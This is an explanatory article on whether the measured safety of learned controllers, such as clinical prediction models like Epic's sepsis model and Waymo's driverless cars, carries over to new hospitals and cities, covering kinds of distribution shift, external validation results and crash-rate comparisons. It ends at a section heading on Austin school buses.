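# Does a Learned Controller's Safety Record Hold at a New Site?

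## What does it mean for a safety record to hold at another site?

A learned controller is a system trained on data to choose actions repeatedly, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, how much insulin to give, or whether to raise an alarm. Clinical decision systems are learned controllers used in medicine. A few act on the patient directly, for instance through a pump, but most estimate a risk and leave a doctor or nurse to act on it. Developers measure a controller's safety at a source site, which may be one hospital, the streets of one city, or a simulator. Someone then wants to use it somewhere else, at a target site. The question is how much of the measured safety carries over to the target site.

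Safety performance means a measured rate or expected amount of harm, such as crashes per mile, missed cases per patient or failures per scenario. A scenario is a short episode of operation, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, from approach to exit.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem in medicine to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall then found the same failure in data from three sites and attributed it to differences in conditional probabilities between the sites. About twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnosis engine built from one site's data could work at others, because surveys showed that the prevalence and presentation of disease vary widely from place to place. Lasko and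 colleagues think one should normally expect such failures.

Many learned controllers also work in a closed loop, where their actions change what they observe next. A car that brakes late must make its next decision from closer to the vehicle ahead. *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes each step of a driving scenario using the probability of an action in the present state and the probability of the next state given the present state and the action. A difference between sites in either probability affects every later step, so an error too small to matter in a single video frame can grow over ten seconds of driving. A sepsis alarm also affects what it observes next, through the staff who respond to it, whereas software that reads an archived X-ray does not.

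### Which conditions occur, and how often

Engineers usually describe where an automated vehicle may drive by its operational design domain, the stated traffic and other conditions they designed it for. The California Code of Regulations defines the term by geographic area, roadway type, speed range, weather, time of day and other constraints. The international standard ISO 34503 adds the target operational domain, the real-world conditions the vehicle may meet. The two domains can differ, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* that the target domain is often broader in practice.

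A list of operating conditions leaves out how often each one occurs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore models an operating domain as a probability distribution over scenarios. In its example, a vehicle drives the same streets in autumn and winter, then in spring and summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the colder half of the year and 9% of the warmer half, though these figures are illustrative. Lasko and colleagues similarly define a hospital site by time as well as place, so the same ward counts as a new site a few years later.

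If a site is a distribution, its failure rate is an average of the failure rates in the separate conditions, each weighted by how often the condition occurs:

R = Σ p(c) · r(c)

Here p(c) is the share of scenarios in condition c, and r(c) is the failure rate within that condition. An invented example with two conditions shows how much the weights p(c) can matter.

| Invented site | Share of rain | Failures per clear scenario | Failures per rainy scenario | Overall rate |
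|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source site | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00019 |
| Target site, same risk in rain | 40% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00046 |
| Target site, worse roads in rain | 40% | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.00206 |

Both sites satisfy an operational design domain of "city streets, clear or rain". Moving the controller from the source site to the target multiplies the failure rate by about 2.4, even though the controller performs just as well as before in every condition. If the target site also has poor drainage that raises the risk of failure in a rainy scenario to 0.005, the overall rate becomes 0.00206, nearly eleven times the source rate. An assessor with perfect weather statistics for both cities would have predicted 0.00046, which is too low by a factor of four and a half.

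The source record also has little data on rain, which matters more at the target site because it rains there four times as often. Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 scenarios at the source site are rainy, and if the true failure rate in rain is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that none of them ends in failure. The assessor could easily see no failures in rain at the source site and rely on that record at the target site.

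Describing a real site takes far more than two conditions. In the 2025 paper, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic, speed) with only two levels each, which already gives 32 combinations. Nobody knows how often each combination truly occurs at the target site, so an assessor has to estimate the frequencies from limited observation. Various distance measures can then quantify how much two sites differ, but only on the factors that someone chose to record. Those factors are also coarse. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of conditions as people describe them from the distribution of pixels that the cameras deliver. More rain changes the pixels, but different street lighting might too, and two cities can match on every recorded factor while their camera images differ.

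### Same, below a limit, or no worse

The claim that a safety record holds at the target site may mean that the failure rate there is the same as at the source, no higher than at the source, or below some limit. These meanings are easy to confuse, but the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

The strictest claim is that the rate is the same at both sites. No finite record can establish exact equality, so in practice this means equality within some tolerance. The claim is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an average rate can stay the same while the risks under particular conditions change. In the invented example, a target site with the bad roads but only 2% rain would have a rate of 0.000198, almost the same as the source site's, although each rainy scenario there is five times as dangerous as at the source site.

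A claim about a limit ignores the comparison altogether. The 2026 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues uses 0.001 failures per scenario as the limit in its worked example. By that standard the rainy target site passes at 0.00046, even though its risk has more than doubled, and the one with bad roads fails. The limit may itself depend on place. According to UN News (2026), a new UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and requires performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. Human drivers presumably crash more in rain as well, so a human benchmark is probably looser in a wet city than in a dry one. (The regulation is still a draft: a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives the contracting parties six months to object, and more than a fifth of them would have to do so to stop it.)

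Regulators have long used the "no worse" claim. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues connect it with the rule in transport safety that a changed system be "globally at least equivalent" and with "substantial equivalence" in American medical device law. In their framework, the assessor states a probability that the new site is no worse than the old. They suggest setting it high if the new site has a smaller share of adverse scenarios, and they use 0.9. That inference seems fair for one city in two seasons, where the roads stay the the same, but it is much weaker between two cities. A city with half the source site's rain but the bad drainage would have a failure rate of 0.000345, almost twice the source rate.

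Showing that a controller is no worse at a new site than at its source site is also only as reassuring as the source record. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* tested models that predict death in intensive care on two American databases, eICU and MIMIC. When the researchers moved the models from eICU to MIMIC, the random forest suppressed predictions of death more than any other model at its fixed decision threshold. But the same failure had already appeared in testing on eICU, so a "no worse" claim could be true of such a model without protecting anyone. The claim supports a conclusion that the failure rate at the new site is below a given limit only if the source rate was already below it.

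### What can differ between two sites

Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target sites in the conditions the system encounters or in how those conditions lead to outcomes. The kind of shift determines whether the source site's safety record can be used after a correction.

Under covariate shift, the mix of situations changes while the risk within each situation stays the same. Going from 10% to 40% rain, with the same risk in rain, is a pure example. Another is moving a model for brain scans to a hospital with younger patients. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this population shift and point out that the predictor stays valid at the new hospital. Its average error can still change because the mix has changed, but an assessor can correct for that by giving more weight to the source cases that are more common at the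 target site. This correction only works for situations that occurred at the source site, so if it never snowed there, reweighting can't produce a failure rate for snow.

Prevalence shift means that the share of cases with the condition changes while the cases themselves look the same. For example, suppose a hypothetical sepsis alarm catches 90% of true cases and also goes off for 10% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 1% of patients have sepsis, it misses one case per 1,000 patients, and one alarm in twelve is correct. Where 10% have sepsis, it misses ten per 1,000, and half of its alarms are correct. The second hospital has ten times as many missed cases per patient, but its alarms are more often correct, so whether the system is less safe there depends on which measure the safety case uses. The same arithmetic applies to a pedestrian detector when a car moves from a suburb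 to a city centre where pedestrians look the same but are ten times as common. Castro and colleagues note that one can reweight for the target prevalence if it is known, for example from an epidemiological study.

Concept shift is harder to deal with. It occurs when the same observed situation carries a different risk at the target site, as rain does on the badly drained roads. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example from four Boston hospitals in one health system. At Massachusetts General, a longer stay was associated with a lower chance of readmission within 30 days, and each extra day multiplied the odds by 0.981. The multiplier was 1.013 at Brigham and Women's and 1.010 at Faulkner. Ten extra days were therefore associated with about 17% lower odds at Massachusetts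 General and 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. Reweighting for patient mix did not improve predictions across hospitals, which is consistent with concept shift. However, the models had little accuracy to lose, because even at the hospitals where they were trained, they ranked patients only a little better than chance in three of four cases.

We can't tell from the data why a long stay should mean opposite things in two hospitals a few miles apart. Perhaps one keeps patients until they are stable and the other keeps the ones who are hardest to place. If so, recording the reason for each long stay would turn much of the concept shift into covariate shift, just as recording standing water would on the roads. What counts as "the same situation" depends on what people write down. Lasko and colleagues make a related point about laboratory tests. Hospitals differ in which tests they order,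 when they order them and how they measure the result, and a powerful model can learn all of these differences from the data.

Even the outcome can mean something different at a new site. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* used a stay of more than four days as the outcome to predict, and acknowledges in its discussion that such a stay may mean something different at another hospital because of discharge criteria, chest-tube practice and bed management.

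Under dynamics shift, the controlled vehicle, robot or patient responds differently to the same action. A warehouse robot given the same braking command slides further on a polished floor than on rough concrete. The same dose from an insulin controller lowers blood glucose for longer in patients with failing kidneys, who clear insulin slowly. In a closed loop, the controller then makes its next decision from a state that may never have occurred at the source site.

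Authors don't use the names of these shifts consistently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists seven other names for prevalence shift, including "label shift". *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also treats "label shift" and "prevalence shift" as synonyms. But *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in the relation between features and outcome, which is concept shift. A hospital that reads about a correction for label shift needs to check which shift the term refers to, because a correction for prevalence does not fix a changed relation.

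### Shift that the controller causes

A system's own use causes some of the difference between its safety record and later experience. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, observe that an effective prediction model may lead to better treatment, and that the better outcomes may then gradually reduce the model's measured performance. Similarly, if a cautious car always stops for people at the kerb, local people may learn to step out in front of it, and the car then meets a scenario that was rare in its first months.

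Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and that prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 40. The source hospital then records 20 deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients, and the 20 patients whose treatment worked look like false alarms. A target hospital with the same alarm and identical patients, but too few nurses at night, could record close to 40 deteriorations, because the source hospital's record depended on its staff as well as the alarm.

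Treatment can distort a record even before any model is in use. Lasko and colleagues revisit a 1997 model of death from pneumonia in which patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others. These patients did survive more often, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. Many later accounts blamed machine learning for the mistake, but Lasko and colleagues argue that the model had correctly estimated survival under usual inpatient care, while its users wanted to know who would survive if sent home.

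## How much does performance change when clinical systems move between hospitals?

Clinical models usually rank patients less well at a new hospital than at the one where researchers built them, but the size of the loss varies widely. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Researchers measure the loss through external validation, which means testing a fixed model on data from a hospital that played no part in building it. In the studies below, the AUROC mostly falls by between 0.01 and 0.2, and occasionally it doesn't fall at all.

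A model can also become unsafe even if it still ranks patients by risk as well as before. Its predicted risks may stop matching the observed frequencies, which is a calibration failure. The alert threshold, the score at which the model raises an alarm, may also catch far fewer cases than before.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health record software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated that version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems just after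 each had switched to it. For each system, they calculated the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC (95% interval) | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 (0.85–0.86) | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 (0.90–0.91) | 37 | 25% |
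| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 35 | 20% |

The intervals are narrow, so chance can't explain the differences between the four hospital systems. They don't predict performance at a fifth, because an interval for a new hospital has to allow for how much hospitals differ. For safety, the thresholds are more worrying than the AUROCs. Michigan would have needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so the model would have caught fewer than that with Emory's threshold of 37.

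All four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on, so the table shows the variation that remains after local tuning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals around Boston. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not affect treatment. Its AUROC was 0.86 (0.85–0.87), well within the range of the tuned versions. Tuning may therefore matter less than expected, although this study used different hospitals and a different test for organ failure.

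That 0.86 comes from counting each hospital stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. This makes the model look better than it is, partly because patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, so it had little time to raise a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead measured how well the scores at a given moment predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 (0.57–0.65). Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered it to 0.53. The counting method changed the AUROC by more than any difference between hospitals in the table, so comparing two hospitals is of little use unless both counted in the same way.

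The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, performed worse in external validation than Epic had reported. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of them with sepsis. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

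Part of that gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

In 2023, Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one network. The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combines those nine hospitals with two other studies and gets a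 pooled AUROC of 0.65 (0.61–0.70). Its heterogeneity index is 99.7%, so almost none of the variation between results looks like chance, but with more than 900,000 patients, even modest differences would produce a figure like that.

In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. The first version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the second version did better at every one. But the second version was also weaker at the two systems that consisted only of a large referral hospital, which had the most sepsis. It seems to have kept some of the first version's weakness with sicker patients.

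### Ranking, calibration and the alert threshold

Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it goes off for 80% of patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of patients without it. At a prevalence of p, the share of its alarms that are true is:

share true = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

At a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, the alarm catches 56 of the 70 cases among 1,000 patients and gives false alarms for 93 of the other 930, so 38% of alarms are true. At a hospital where 2% have sepsis, it catches 16 of the 20 cases among 1,000 patients and gives false alarms for 98 of the other 980, so only 14% of alarms are true. Nurses at the second hospital respond to about a quarter fewer alarms (114 instead of 149) but help less than a third as many patients. The real health systems in the table above span about the same range of prevalence.

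The AUROC is identical at these two hospitals because it compares patients with sepsis to patients without it, and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Calibration changes. If a predicted risk of 20% was accurate at the first hospital, a patient with the same findings at the second has a risk of about 6%, because the odds shrink by the same factor as the hospital-wide odds of sepsis. A rule such as "call the doctor at 20%" would then apply to patients whose true risk is less than a third of that. The second hospital can correct the predictions for its own prevalence, but only if nothing else has changed.

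Usually more than the prevalence changes between hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues broke down their results by age, using the same alert threshold of 25. Among patients under 34, 0.7% had sepsis and 22.9% of alarms were true. Among patients over 69, sepsis was ten times as common, yet only 13.7% of alarms were true. Applying the younger group's sensitivity and specificity to the older group's prevalence would predict about 77%. The prediction fails because specificity dropped from 99.2% to 67.8%, as many older patients without sepsis have vital signs and blood results that look like it. The AUROC also fell, from 0.87 to 0.75. A hospital with much older patients than the source site should therefore expect a smaller share of true alarms than its sepsis rate alone would predict.

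Published studies often don't report calibration, which a hospital would need in order to check how a model's performance changes at a new site. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes of sepsis in intensive care, and found that 38 reported calibration. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, found that 15 of 29 studies of delirium models did. The studies that reported calibration may not have measured it at a new hospital.

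### Why performance drops

A model for assessing children with suspected appendicitis performed worse when tested at a second German hospital. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) trained models on 430 patients in Regensburg and tested them on 301 in Düsseldorf. The AUROC of their random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, fell from 0.96 to 0.85 for diagnosing appendicitis and from 0.90 to 0.75 for recognising complicated cases. At the original threshold of 0.5, sensitivity and specificity for the diagnosis both fell.

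The Düsseldorf children were younger than the Regensburg children and had more signs of appendicitis on examination. In Düsseldorf, 76% had appendicitis and 80% had surgery, compared with 57% and 38% in Regensburg. Among children whose records noted whether the appendix was visible on ultrasound, ultrasound showed it in 24% of cases in Düsseldorf and 65% in Regensburg. The Düsseldorf data included no measurements of blood flow in the appendix. Some of these differences come from the mix of patients, and some from how each hospital examines, records and treats them.

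The AUROC for predicting surgery fell from 0.94 to 0.85 after the move to Düsseldorf. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged patients who are true cases at each level of sensitivity, rose from 0.92 to 0.96. That rise is misleading because surgery was much more common in Düsseldorf, which would have raised the score for random guessing from 0.38 to 0.81.

Adding 80% of the Düsseldorf patients to the training data didn't help much. The random forest's AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.87 for diagnosis and fell slightly to 0.83 for surgery. Only about 60 patients were left for testing the retrained models, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08, so the test could easily have missed a useful gain.

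Case mix is probably the most common reason for a drop, and it varies even within a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services at one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages overstate or understate the difference by an unknown amount. The Epic results fit this explanation. At Emory, where the model did well, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. At Michigan, only 39% did, and sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to distinguish from the condition that brought the patient in.

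Equipment matters most for models that read images. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review by Jukić, Čulina and colleagues (2026), describes a model that detects a corneal dystrophy from microscope images. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.77 on external images. Another model, built to predict which corneal grafts will need a second procedure, fell from 0.964 to 0.875 with a different surgeon and imaging setup. Jukić and colleagues suspect that models can learn the look of one manufacturer's images instead of the disease.

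In the best-known case, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from, and ranking the images by system alone, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but 0.815 on images from a third, where this difference in pneumonia rates could not help it. Pooling data from several hospitals can therefore raise a model's test score without improving its ability to detect disease.

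Differences in coding and definitions change measured performance even when the model and the patients stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one locally trained model on 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions of sepsis. The share of alarms that were correct and how far ahead they came varied substantially with the definition.

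Reported results can leave out cases that a model misses because of a hospital's workflow. The second version of Epic's sepsis model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory, because hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood. If the excluded patients count as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of cases in the table catches about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory, so the same model would be safer at a hospital with a faster laboratory.

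Alerts can also change the records researchers use to judge them. The definition of sepsis in the four-system study requires that staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case can be counted as sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which suggests the effect was small there. However, all four had used the old model's alerts, so those historical rates may already include some of the effect.

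### When performance holds

Some models perform nearly as well at new hospitals. Epic's model for unplanned readmission had an AUROC of 0.73 at Epic's own test site and a pooled 0.70 (0.68–0.73) in five outside studies, according to the same meta-analysis of Epic tools. Sepsis Watch, built at Duke University Hospital, is another likely example. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports a test of the system on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, describes its performance across health systems as strong and notes that such results remain uncommon.

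Training on several hospitals may help, despite the problem that Zech and colleagues found. Jukić and colleagues describe a model that predicts which patients will need a corneal transplant after cataract surgery, built from 240 eyes at five hospitals. Its overall AUROC was 0.94. When the researchers trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each hospital, the average AUROC was about 0.91. With so few eyes per hospital, the model could have done much worse at one of them without changing the average much.

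Transfer between two hospitals can also work better in one direction than in the other. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, built models that recognise heart failure from clinical notes, diagnosis codes and medications at two Boston hospitals, with 1,400 notes from each. The model from Beth Israel Deaconess had an AUROC of 0.968 (0.957–0.976) at Massachusetts General, while the model from Massachusetts General had an AUROC of 0.927 (0.908–0.944) at Beth Israel Deaconess. Prevalence can't explain the gap, since the counts give about 30% and 32% positive notes at the two hospitals.

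The Beth Israel notes may have been better training material, or the Massachusetts General notes may be easier to classify. The samples also differed in size, with notes from 1,398 patients at Massachusetts General and only 428 at Beth Israel. Whatever the reason, a successful move from hospital A to hospital B is weak evidence about a move from B to A. A measure of distance between hospitals that gives the same number in both directions could not have predicted the difference in performance.

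It is hard to know how typical these results are, because most models are never tested at a second hospital. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found external validation in 14 of 47 studies. Mazza and colleagues found it in 27 of 75, and Huang and colleagues found external ranking results in 12 of 29. Teams decide whether to run such a test and whether to publish it, and a team whose model fails elsewhere may well revise it. That would make the published drops in performance too small on average. There is probably also some bias in the other direction, since the failure of a product used in hundreds of hospitals is easier to publish than its success. None of these reviews measured either effect.

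The published results for kidney models are also uneven. Shi and colleagues list one model whose AUROC barely changed, from 0.902 to 0.889, and another whose AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.656. A third improved from 0.940 to 0.951, but this result is not reliable because the same entry gives a sensitivity and specificity of 1.000, which would make the AUROC exactly 1 on the same data. Many of the studies draw on the same few American research databases, so "external" often means another of those databases rather than a hospital like the one considering the model.

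Performance measured at the development hospital can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues rated 44 of the 47 studies at high risk of bias, and a model that has overfitted a small dataset will look better at its development hospital than it is. It would then also do worse on new patients from that same hospital. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, cite a sepsis model whose performance fell from 0.86 at its development hospital to 0.76 elsewhere. Some of that 0.10 drop might have happened without a change of hospital, and only testing on later patients at the development hospital can show how much.

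### A treatment policy moved from the US to the Netherlands

The models discussed so far leave staff to decide what to do, whereas a treatment policy chooses the action. In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model*, Roggeveen and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions with the best expected outcome, to choose doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. They trained the policy on the American MIMIC data and then applied it to an intensive-care database from Amsterdam. The patients and the doctors' habits differed markedly between the two. The researchers estimated that the policy would have done better than the doctors in both places.

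No patient received treatment from the policy, however. The estimates come from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what doctors did to work out what would have happened under different decisions. One standard method gives each patient in the records a weight:

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action a in the patient's state s at time t, b is the probability that the doctors would choose it, and Π denotes the product of the ratios over all of the patient's decisions. The average outcome with these weights estimates what the policy would achieve. Patients count heavily if their doctors acted as the policy would have, and little or not at all otherwise.

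This method quickly runs out of data. As an invented example, suppose each of 5,000 patients has ten dosing decisions, and doctors choose the policy's recommended dose 60% of the time. The chance that all ten decisions match is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the estimate rests on about 30 patients. If six of them died, the estimated death rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%, which is too wide to show whether the policy saves many lives or causes many deaths.

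Analysts must also estimate b from the records, and errors in that estimate multiply in the same way. If they overestimate the doctors' probability by 10% at every step, a patient's weight is too small by a factor of about 2.6 after ten steps. Other methods of off-policy evaluation rely less on these weights, but they need a model of how patients respond to treatment, and that model may be wrong at the new hospital.

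The remaining problem is that doctors act on things the database doesn't contain, and more data would not fix that. Roggeveen and colleagues' policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. If doctors give extra fluid to patients who look worse than their recorded numbers suggest, those patients will die more often and the fluid will appear harmful. The same kind of distortion made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. Doctors in Boston and Amsterdam may well share this habit, and estimates from both databases would then favour the low-fluid policy for the same wrong reason. Good results at a second hospital are real evidence for a predictor, because the outcomes there can contradict its predictions. The Amsterdam estimate is much weaker evidence for the treatment policy, since the estimates from the two databases could agree and both be wrong about what the policy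 would do to patients.

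## How much does performance change when driving systems and robots move to new places?

Driverless cars operate at their target sites, unlike the sepsis treatment policy, so people can count what goes wrong there. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest public record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates its own crash rates from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. It compares them with a human benchmark it derives from police-reported crashes in the same areas. The table covers crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault.

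| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |
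| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo publishes the rates and benchmarks. The intervals in the table were calculated with Waymo's method, an exact Poisson interval, from the crash counts implied by its rates. Those counts range from 7 in Atlanta to 58 in Los Angeles. All five intervals lie well below the human rate for the same city, so on this measure Waymo's advantage over local drivers has held in all five cities.

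The size of the advantage depends heavily on the local drivers. Waymo's own rate varies by a factor of about 1.7 between cities, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.4. San Francisco shows the largest reduction mainly because people there crash so often. Los Angeles has a Waymo rate about 50% above that of Phoenix, so a claim that the system is "no worse" there than in Phoenix would probably fail, while a claim that it beats local drivers passes easily. (The interval for that ratio runs from about 1.05 to 2.2, and picking out one pair of cities from ten makes the difference look more certain than it is.)

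Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is the correction for covariate shift described earlier. It can't also correct for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages, and none of the five cities gets much snow. TechSpot, a technology news site, points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and that the cars had no passengers for nearly half of their miles. Empty cars have fewer people to injure, but Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Its own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats probably explain little of the gap.

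The figures also combine many software releases. Phoenix has had a public driverless service since 2020 and Austin only since 2024, so newer software presumably did a larger share of the driving in Austin. A difference between the two cities therefore mixes the effects of place and software version, and we can't tell from the data how one fixed controller would have performed in both.

### What the pooled figure hides

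Atlanta contributes about 3% of the miles, so even much worse performance there would barely change the total for all five cities. If Waymo had been in 28 injury crashes in Atlanta instead of 7, four times as many, the five-city reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%. An earlier edition of Waymo's data page left out the Atlanta comparison because the limited mileage had not yet produced statistically significant results.

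Rates also change quickly in cities where Waymo has driven few miles. Austin's injury rate fell from 0.70 to 0.52 per million miles between the March and June 2026 editions of Waymo's figures, because mileage grew by a third while the implied number of crashes stayed at 11. A difference of a few crashes in those three months would have changed the rate noticeably.

The problem is worse for serious injuries and deaths. Waymo lists no such crashes in Austin or Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction in both cities. But at the human rate, there would be only about 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta over the same miles. A fleet that crashed at that rate would have a 3% chance of having no such crashes in Austin and a 15% chance in Atlanta. In Atlanta, the 95% interval extends to 0.43 per million miles, about twice the human benchmark of 0.22. Zero crashes in Atlanta is encouraging, but it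 doesn't yet establish that the cars cause less serious harm than human drivers do. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

People still quote the pooled figure when the cars move somewhere new. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* reports that California let the company expand across 18 counties, and a Waymo spokesperson cited 94% fewer collisions with serious injuries. The data behind that figure included no driverless passenger service in San Diego or Sacramento, two of the places the permit covers.

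An independent analysis found a similar overall advantage but a different pattern between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

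For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost identical to Waymo's 82%. But Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is its largest in the company's own injury data and its second smallest in the IIHS data. The two analyses cover different years, count different crashes and build their benchmarks differently. An assessor would get a different answer from each about where the system transfers worst. The Austin figure is weak evidence either way, because limited service there began only in 2024. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, which no other operator provides, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for other companies' driverless cars.

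### The school buses in Austin

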